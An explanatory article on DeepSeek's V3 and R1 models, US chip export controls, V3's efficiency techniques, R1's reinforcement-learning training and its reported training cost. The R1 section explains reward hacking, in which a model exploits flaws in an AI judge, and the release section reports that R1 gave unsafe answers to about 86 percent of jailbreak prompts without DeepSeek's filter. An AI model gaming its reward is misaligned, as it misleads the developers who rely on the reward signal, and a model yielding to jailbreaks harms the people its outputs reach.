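# DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and the debate over America's AI lead and chip controls

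## Chip controls and the American lead before DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that released two language models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Both came close to the best American systems of the time, and anyone could download them. DeepSeek also reported a low training cost. By then the United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China for more than two years, and one week before R1's release it had announced worldwide licensing rules for them. The release of the two models reopened an argument about how long the American lead in AI could last and whether chip controls helped protect it. Over the next two years Washington tightened its restrictions, relaxed some of them, and then tightened them again.

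### Compute, chips and open weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Developers train the model by running it on huge quantities of text and adjusting the weights step by step to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown identify OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

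AI chips do the arithmetic needed to train a model and to use it once it is finished, which is known as inference. They grew out of graphics processing units (GPUs), which researchers began using for training around 2010 to 2012. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips. A large training run often uses thousands of chips at once, so the speed at which they exchange data matters as well as the speed of each chip. Developers usually measure the computing used in such a run in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

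Governments that want to slow a rival's AI work have a practical reason to start with the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse a buyer, an inspector can count them, and a cluster of thousands is hard to hide. A small number of firms also dominate key steps in making them. The paper lists algorithmic progress among the limits of this approach, since better methods get more out of the chips a country already has.

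An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone may download and run, such as Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023. A company that keeps its weights closed and sells access over a network can charge users, watch for misuse and cut people off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this, and it cannot take them back. Open release is therefore one of the fastest ways for an AI capability to spread from its first developers to other companies and countries, a process called diffusion. Capabilities also spread through published research, employees who change jobs, theft, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

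### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship its A100 or forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported that the requirement also covered future Nvidia chips that matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip connection. A general rule followed on 7 October 2022 and also covered chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) said the rule was meant to restrict China's ability to "purchase and manufacture certain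 high-end chips used in military applications".

The controls covered a chip only if it met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid them by slowing the connection between chips. It cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second in the A800 and H800, its versions for China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* records that Nvidia was marketing the H800 as a licence-free alternative to the H100 by March 2023. DeepSeek later used the H800.

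BIS concluded that such chips offered nearly the same training ability as the ones it had barred, and on 17 October 2023 it rewrote the test. According to analysts at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, BIS dropped connection speed, kept total processing performance (TPP), its measure of chip speed, and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density reached 5.92. The H800 therefore needed a full licence. The lower TPP threshold addressed the concern that buyers would combine many slower chips. On its own, it would also have covered gaming cards and discontinued hardware, but the density test exempted most of those.

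The 2023 rule also extended the controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, and applied them to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS applied a presumption of denial to China, meaning it refuses an application unless there are exceptional reasons to grant it. Elsewhere it sometimes reviewed applications case by case. In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse an application for H100s from an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but would review one from a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case. The rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting H100s remotely in data centres abroad, including from American cloud providers.

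*All In*, an analysis by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, interpreted the 2023 package as a warning to chip designers against building a high-performance chip for China, because "the rules will catch up". Nvidia still announced one, the H20, in November 2023. It was an H100 with fewer processing cores, which brought it under the speed limits, and with fast memory that suits inference. The H20 was still legal to sell in China when DeepSeek released V3 and R1.

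Each round took months, and Chinese buyers used the time to stock up. The H800 was on sale for about seven months before BIS acted to restrict it. By December 2024, when BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component AI chips depend on, the press had been reporting the plan for half a year and the Chinese company Huawei had built up a stockpile, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The controls in force on a given date are therefore a poor guide to the hardware Chinese laboratories had at the time.

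### The AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, described it as a shift from controls aimed at China and a handful of other countries to a system that dictated who could import advanced chips, how many, and where the chips could go.

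The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could receive chips without a licence. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed under the presumption of denial. For the middle tier, which covered most of the world, BIS would presume approval until a country had used up an allocation measured in TPP, then refuse. Small orders did not count towards the allocation. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), a law firm's summary, puts the limit for such orders at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 5,600 chips at the 4,800 threshold and far fewer of the fastest ones.

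Large cloud companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. Under the conditions laid out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a holder had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American holders had to keep at least half in the United States.

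The Framework also restricted exports of model weights. It applied to closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, ten times the 10²⁵ level that GPT-4 had been the first to pass. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open one, whatever its training compute. Under this second exemption, the release of a stronger open-weight model would lift the restrictions on every closed model it overtook. BIS included no such mechanism in the chip rules.

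The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the scheme as a two-tiered world order that was unlikely to work and might have the opposite of its intended effect. Rhodium Group thought some of the caps defied market logic and could soon be out of date. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule shortly before then.

### What falling costs do to a lead

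DeepSeek's models mattered to this debate because they looked cheap, and lower costs affect a lead in two ways. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. Together they determine how much performance a given budget buys, which rises every year. This has an access effect, as more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, as those with the largest budgets can reach higher levels.

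The cost of training AI models had already fallen sharply before DeepSeek. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price.

Suppose the cost of training falls tenfold, and every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score. Three developers have budgets of $100 million, $10 million and $1 million. These numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern.

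| Developer | Score before | After costs fall tenfold | Same, if no model can score above 62 | Same, if the leader also spends ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader ($100 million) | 60 | 70 | 62 | 80 |
| Follower ($10 million) | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Small laboratory ($1 million) | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

After the fall, the follower matches what used to be the best model in the world for a tenth of the original price, which is the access effect. The leader has meanwhile moved to 70 and is as far ahead as before. If the leader also raises its spending, which Pilz and colleagues regard as the usual historical pattern, the gap doubles. If performance has a ceiling, however, the leader runs out of room to improve and the follower closes to within two points.

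All of this assumes that everyone benefits equally from the better methods. If the leader invents them and keeps them secret, the follower stays at 50 and the leader still reaches 70. If the follower invents them, it draws level at 60 until the leader copies them, which is easy if they are published. There is also some evidence that laboratories with more compute benefit more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its extrapolated efficiency gains to two innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. A laboratory with few chips would therefore gain less from them than the average figures.

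The best empirical test supports the model fairly well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic progress common to the whole field was worth a factor of 7.5. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell fiftyfold, which is the access effect. The result rests mainly on one benchmark, though a mathematics test showed a similar pattern.

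Whether a gap closes also depends on how it is measured. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer with a fixed budget eventually converges with one whose spending grows exponentially. On measures without a limit, the gap usually persists. If two models improve from answering 90 and 99 percent of questions correctly to 99 and 99.9 percent, the difference shrinks from nine points to less than one, but the weaker model still makes ten times as many mistakes. The gap will seem nearly closed to someone who needs only an adequate answer, but not to someone who needs a long chain of steps to come out right.

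Diffusion also slows as a follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower's speed as the sum of its own research and a copying term proportional to the remaining gap. If the leader halts with a raw lead of six months and the follower takes twelve months to draw level, copying must account for about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. Those two figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 80 percent is an illustration and not direct evidence about China. The slowdown is still a reason not to extrapolate from a follower's fastest months.

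### Three measures of leadership

American officials have used "leadership" in AI to mean at least three things. One is the gap between the best American and foreign models. Brainard (2024) used the word in this sense in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* when she called leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security.

Another measure is the share of the world's computing power. The quotas in the Diffusion Framework make sense only on this measure, because they governed where chips were located and did not restrict what anyone built with them. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the combined share of the United States and China at about 90 percent of the compute used to develop and run frontier systems.

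The last is share of use, meaning whose chips and models the rest of the world builds on. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's strategy, says whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest as a "diffusion marathon" of adoption, while most of Washington sees it as a sprint to a single breakthrough.

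These measures can move in opposite directions. A free Chinese model slightly behind the frontier could take users from American companies without narrowing the gap at the top. Selling Nvidia chips to China keeps Chinese developers on American hardware, which helps America's share of use but lowers its share of compute. Much of the disagreement over chip controls arises because people have different measures in mind.

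### Two predictions

One argument is that restrictions should loosen as capability spreads, because a control reduces American companies' sales and achieves little if a rival can reach the same capability with fewer or older chips, or can simply download it. Rhodium Group recounts that after R1, some people argued that rapid efficiency gains had invalidated the premise of the chip controls that competing at the frontier requires masses of cutting-edge hardware. The Framework's exemption for closed models weaker than open ones followed the same reasoning.

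The opposite answer is that governments guard a narrower lead harder because it feels more precarious. In early 2025, Rhodium Group itself thought the ban would likely widen to chips below the existing thresholds, such as the H20. The findings of Mertens and colleagues lend this answer some support, since if compute drives the frontier, chips are the input most worth withholding. Fogelson and colleagues add that when many actors can build capable models, regulating each of them becomes difficult, and enforcement may have to shift to the hardware.

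The first prediction relies on the access effect and the second on the performance effect. Both effects operate together, so both predictions can come true for different things. A government might give up on controlling weights that are already public and tighten chip controls in the same year. Not every tightening supports the second prediction, however. BIS barred the H800 in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released V3, because Nvidia had designed the chip to get around the previous rule.

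## How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

### From hedge fund to AI laboratory

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015. The fund built its first computing cluster in 2019. By 2021 Liang was buying Nvidia chips in bulk for an AI project, and he reportedly obtained 10,000 A100s before America restricted chip exports to China in 2022. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research company that would work towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In July it spun the company off as DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou with Liang as chief executive. Venture capital firms were reluctant to invest because they doubted they could sell their stakes soon, so DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money. In 2024 the company said it was focused on research, and it had no immediate plans to commercialise its work.

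DeepSeek had released several models before V3. In November 2023 the company released a general-purpose model with the same architecture as Meta's original Llama. Over the next six months it published a new way of dividing up a model's parameters, a more efficient training algorithm for reasoning, and DeepSeek-V2, which needed much less memory to run. V3 and R1 build on all of these.

DeepSeek posted V3's weights without documentation on 25 December 2024 and formally released the model, with a paper, the next day. It released R1 on 20 January 2025. It had offered a preview of R1 online since 20 November 2024, but without the weights.

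### How V3 saved computing

V3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters to process every token.

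V3 uses a mixture of experts. Its feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion, or about 5.5 percent, for each token. V3 therefore needs roughly as much arithmetic per token as a 37-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's training compute.

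Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for each token, 11 times as many as V3. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that Meta trained it on a similar amount of text and needed 11 times as many GPU-hours. The similar ratios suggest that V3's mixture of experts accounts for most of the difference in GPU-hours, although the companies also used different chips and number formats.

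The approach predates DeepSeek. The report cites a 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues and a 2021 system, GShard. DeepSeek's own variant, from January 2024, uses smaller experts and adds a few "shared" ones that process every token. V3 added a better way to spread work evenly among the experts. A component called the router scores each expert for each token and picks the highest-scoring ones. Without correction, a few experts receive most of the tokens, and the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier models corrected this by penalising uneven loads during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse.

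V3 attaches an adjustable bias to each expert and picks the experts with the highest score plus bias. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a fixed amount and raises the bias of underused ones. Suppose a token scores 0.60 with expert A and 0.55 with expert B, and only one can take it. With both biases at zero, the token goes to A. If A has been overloaded and its bias has fallen to −0.10, its total is 0.50 and the token goes to B. The bias affects only which expert is chosen. B's output is still weighted by its original score, so the correction interferes little with what the model learns. DeepSeek kept a penalty only to prevent extreme imbalance within a single piece of text.

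In the attention part, the problem is memory. To produce each new token, the model uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Storing them saves recalculating them, but in a long conversation they take up a lot of memory. Multi-head latent attention compresses them. The model multiplies each token's internal vector **h** by a matrix W to get a much shorter vector, **c** = W**h**, and stores **c**. It later reconstructs the keys and values by multiplying **c** by two further matrices. It also stores one small extra key that records the token's position. DeepSeek took this method from V2. It saves memory mainly when people use the model, so it affects DeepSeek's prices more than its training costs.

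Language models ordinarily learn to predict the next token. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict tokens further ahead, a technique called multi-token prediction that it credits to a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues. DeepSeek found that this improved benchmark scores. The extra predictions can also speed up the finished model by serving as guesses at the coming text, because checking a guess is faster than generating the same tokens one at a time.

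DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An 8-bit number needs half as much memory and takes half as long to send, and the H800 can in principle multiply such numbers twice as fast. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, and small rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens. DeepSeek therefore used mixed precision, with more bits for the steps where errors do the most damage. Researchers had worked on low-precision training since at least 2017, and DeepSeek showed that 8-bit training worked for a very large model.

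The last saving came from the way the chips exchanged data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and spread the experts across them, so the chips constantly had to send tokens to one another and could sit idle while they waited. DeepSeek designed a schedule, DualPipe, in which each chip computes on one batch of data while another batch is in transit. Its engineers also wrote custom low-level code to make full use of the links inside each server and the network between servers. Together these measures allowed nearly all of the communication to happen while the chips were computing.

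The chip controls explain only part of this work. To satisfy the 2022 rule, Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to other chips in the same server. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a bottleneck in traffic between servers, which a laboratory with unrestricted H100s would face too. The controls are more clearly relevant to tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each layer's calculations across several chips and relies heavily on the links inside a server. DeepSeek reduced V3's memory use enough to train without it, which would have saved time on any cluster, but more on one with H800s.

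### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its own. The company started from V3-Base, the version of V3 trained only to predict text, and first built an experimental model, R1-Zero.

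DeepSeek trained R1-Zero entirely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a model on worked examples, many of them written by people. DeepSeek skipped that step because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. It used questions whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with a single numerical answer or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

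DeepSeek also decided against using a second neural network as a judge. Over a long training run, a model tends to find answers that exploit the judge's flaws, which is known as reward hacking. A simple rule that compares the model's numerical answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), came from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics. For each question the model produces a group of answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case, and each answer receives a reward r. The algorithm then calculates an advantage A for each answer, which measures how much better or worse it was than the rest of its group:

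Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. If a group of four answers has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and last answers more likely and the middle two less likely.

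If only the first answer is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer now gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each, so a rare success affects training more than a common one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The method therefore needs questions that the model can solve only some of the time.

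Two safeguards limit how far the model moves. Let ρ be the new probability of an answer divided by its old probability. For each answer, training tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising the probability of a good answer beyond the upper limit brings no further benefit. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, the team set ε to 10, so an answer could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. A tighter limit discarded the learning signal from too many tokens. The team also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

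GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less memory and computing power. The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model alongside the first to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will receive. The second model is typically about as large as the first, so it greatly increases the memory and computing power required. The prediction is also especially hard for long chains of reasoning, because the model may later abandon what it has written so far. GRPO doesn't need this prediction because it compares each answer with the others in its group. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, proximal policy optimization did much worse than GRPO at its default setting but came close after careful tuning.

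R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating 512 answers to 32 questions in each step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. As it began to recheck its work, which nobody had programmed it to do, its answers grew much longer and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Some of the improvement came from the team doubling the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, when accuracy and length both jumped.

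Some of this ability may already have been present in V3-Base before reinforcement learning. Its training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, so it may have contained many examples of step-by-step reasoning. To test this, DeepSeek applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that predates o1. It scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, against 7.9 percent for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning therefore adds something even without examples from a reasoning model, but it took a far larger base model to reach the high seventies. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The method was therefore inexpensive only for a laboratory that already had a model like V3.

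### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it performed poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek fixed these problems in four further stages and tested the model after each. ArenaHard, in the last column, uses another AI model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Version | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
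| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 92.3 |

For the first stage, the team collected correct answers from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style, V3 did the same for more of it, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning V3-Base on this small set produced a model that followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored nearly 19 points lower on the AIME.

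The second stage recovered most of that loss. It used the same rewards as R1-Zero, plus one for staying in the target language, equal to the share of words written in it. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, this reward slightly reduced coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it for readability.

In the third stage, the team had the model answer each of a large set of questions several times and kept only the correct, readable answers, which yielded about 600,000 examples of reasoning. The team added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many from V3's own training data, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set.

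The last stage added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple rule can measure. Here DeepSeek did use neural networks as judges, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 training steps. When it used the helpfulness judge for longer, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a similar reason for why preference rewards came last, saying they became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

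DeepSeek also used V3 and R1 to train each other. It built R1 on V3's base model and used V3 to rewrite some of R1's training examples and judge some of its answers. It had already used an early R1-series model to teach reasoning to the chat version of V3 that it released in December.

### Small models distilled from R1

DeepSeek also released six much smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, and did not use reinforcement learning on them.

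The smallest version scored 28.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 9.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although it did far worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 percent, not far behind R1. DeepSeek then trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, but it reached only 47.0 percent.

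*DeepSeek-R1* reports that a small model learned much more by copying from a strong reasoning model than it could by itself, with a small fraction of the computing. This may be the paper's most important result for the spread of AI capability, because once one laboratory has done the expensive work, everyone with access to its outputs can get much of the benefit. In the same experiment, however, every distilled model scored below R1 on the AIME. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going further would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

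### Scores and prices at release

DeepSeek compared its models with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, which work like chess ratings.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
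| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 759 | 717 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |

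V3 was clearly ahead of GPT-4o and Claude in mathematics, level with them on general knowledge, and behind Claude in science and at fixing real software. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, where answers are easy to check and DeepSeek had concentrated its training. It trailed o1 in science and code editing, and was 17 points behind on obscure facts. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run.

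DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and the comparison has some weaknesses. The GPT-4o version dated from May 2024, seven months before V3. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so a lead of 0.6 points is meaningless. DeepSeek removed text from its training data that overlapped with test questions, but acknowledged that this would miss paraphrases.

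Later evidence mostly supports the results. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, the model solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 80 percent. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model, in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting. DeepSeek had thus come close to o1 about four months after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model.

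The prices attracted as much attention as the scores. Willison reported that from 8 February 2025, DeepSeek would charge $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens for V3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15, or about 11 and 14 times as much. V3 activates few parameters and needs little memory, which makes a low price plausible, but DeepSeek's costs and profit margin can't be determined from its prices alone.

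Price per token also understates what a reasoning model costs to use. On 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8 percent and generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with an average of 711 tokens, about one-twelfth as many. On the hardest problems, R1 generated more than 18,000 tokens. Reasoning models shift part of the demand for chips from training to inference, for which Nvidia's H20 was well suited.

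### What others could copy

DeepSeek had released V3's weights under its own licence, but it released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, modify and sell the work. The release covered R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, along with code for running them. The full R1 needed a lot of hardware to run. DeepSeek's example setup used 16 H800s, so the distilled models were the practical choice for many users.

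The papers were useful even to laboratories that did not need the weights. They gave the formulas for V3's attention and load balancing, the reward rules for R1-Zero and the order of R1's training stages. They also described two failed approaches that competitors could then avoid. One was to reward individual steps of reasoning, but the steps were hard to define and the rewards were easy to exploit. The other was to search through possible answers as chess programs search through moves, which failed because text offers far more options at each step. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a version published in Nature on 17 September, gave further detail.

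American companies could read all this too, and those with more chips could apply the same techniques on a larger scale. Publication helped laboratories well behind the frontier more, because it gave them a strong base model and a tested method for training models to reason, which they could not have afforded to develop.

DeepSeek withheld most of what others would need to reproduce the models from scratch. It did not release V3's training data and described the 14.8 trillion tokens only in general terms, as web pages and e-books. The code it published with R1 was for running the model, not for training it. A revised version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* promises the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data but has a placeholder where the web address should be.

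The downloadable version of R1 also did not come with the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service. The filter flags conversations that contain certain keywords and has V3 review them, and the service withdraws answers that break its rules. DeepSeek later tested R1 with more than 2,000 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The share of unsafe responses was 4.3 percent with the filter and 85.9 percent without it, compared with 30.4 percent for GPT-4o and 26.2 percent for Anthropic's newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek advised developers to add a similar filter but could not make them do so.

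## What the reported training costs did and did not cover

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

The most quoted number about DeepSeek is $5.576 million, the company's figure for the cost of training V3. Headlines often presented this as the cost of the whole project. The figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which multiplies the GPU-hours used in each stage of training by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

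| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, accounted for about 96 percent of the reported training cost. Context extension then taught V3 to handle longer inputs, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. Post-training turned it into a chat assistant.

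DeepSeek measured the GPU hours, but the dollar figure is hypothetical because it assumes a rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on what it called its own cluster, so it probably paid no rent. At $1 per GPU hour the same run would cost $2.8 million, and at $4 it would cost $11.2 million. Rent is still a reasonable way to price a run, because it spreads the cost of chips, buildings and electricity over the time someone uses them, but the estimate excludes the hours the chips spent on other work.

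Directly below the calculation, DeepSeek states that the figure covers only V3's official training and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment trains a version of a model with one component removed or changed, to find out how much that component contributes. The figure also leaves out salaries. The 5,000 hours of post-training can hardly include the development of the early R1-series model that taught V3 to reason.

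### Checking the GPU-hours

Some people doubted that DeepSeek could have trained such a good model with so little computing. One way to test the claim is to calculate how fast each chip must have run. By the usual rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pre-training used 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion useful operations per second.

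Nvidia lists the H100's top speed as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The H800 does arithmetic just as fast, since Nvidia slowed only its links to other chips. V3's training ran at about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak, or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used both formats, so neither percentage is exact.

No large training run gets close to 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta reached 38 to 43 percent of the 16-bit peak while training its largest Llama 3.1 model. The research group Epoch AI assumed 15 to 35 percent when it estimated what several Chinese companies had spent on training. DeepSeek's figure is therefore good but unremarkable. If DeepSeek had secretly used ten times as many chip hours on the same data, its chips would have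 been running at 3.5 percent of their peak, which would be surprisingly low for engineers who wrote their own low-level code to avoid such waste.

Epoch AI did a similar check on V3 and got 23 percent of the 8-bit peak, because it assumed a slower version of the H800. It attributed the doubts about V3's compute to a misleading comparison with Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute and did much worse on benchmarks but lacked many of V3's architectural improvements.

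In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) later reported that training took 250 billion operations per token, slightly above the rule of thumb, which ignores part of the work of attention. They also reported that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, the same as 2.664 million GPU-hours spread across 2,048 chips.

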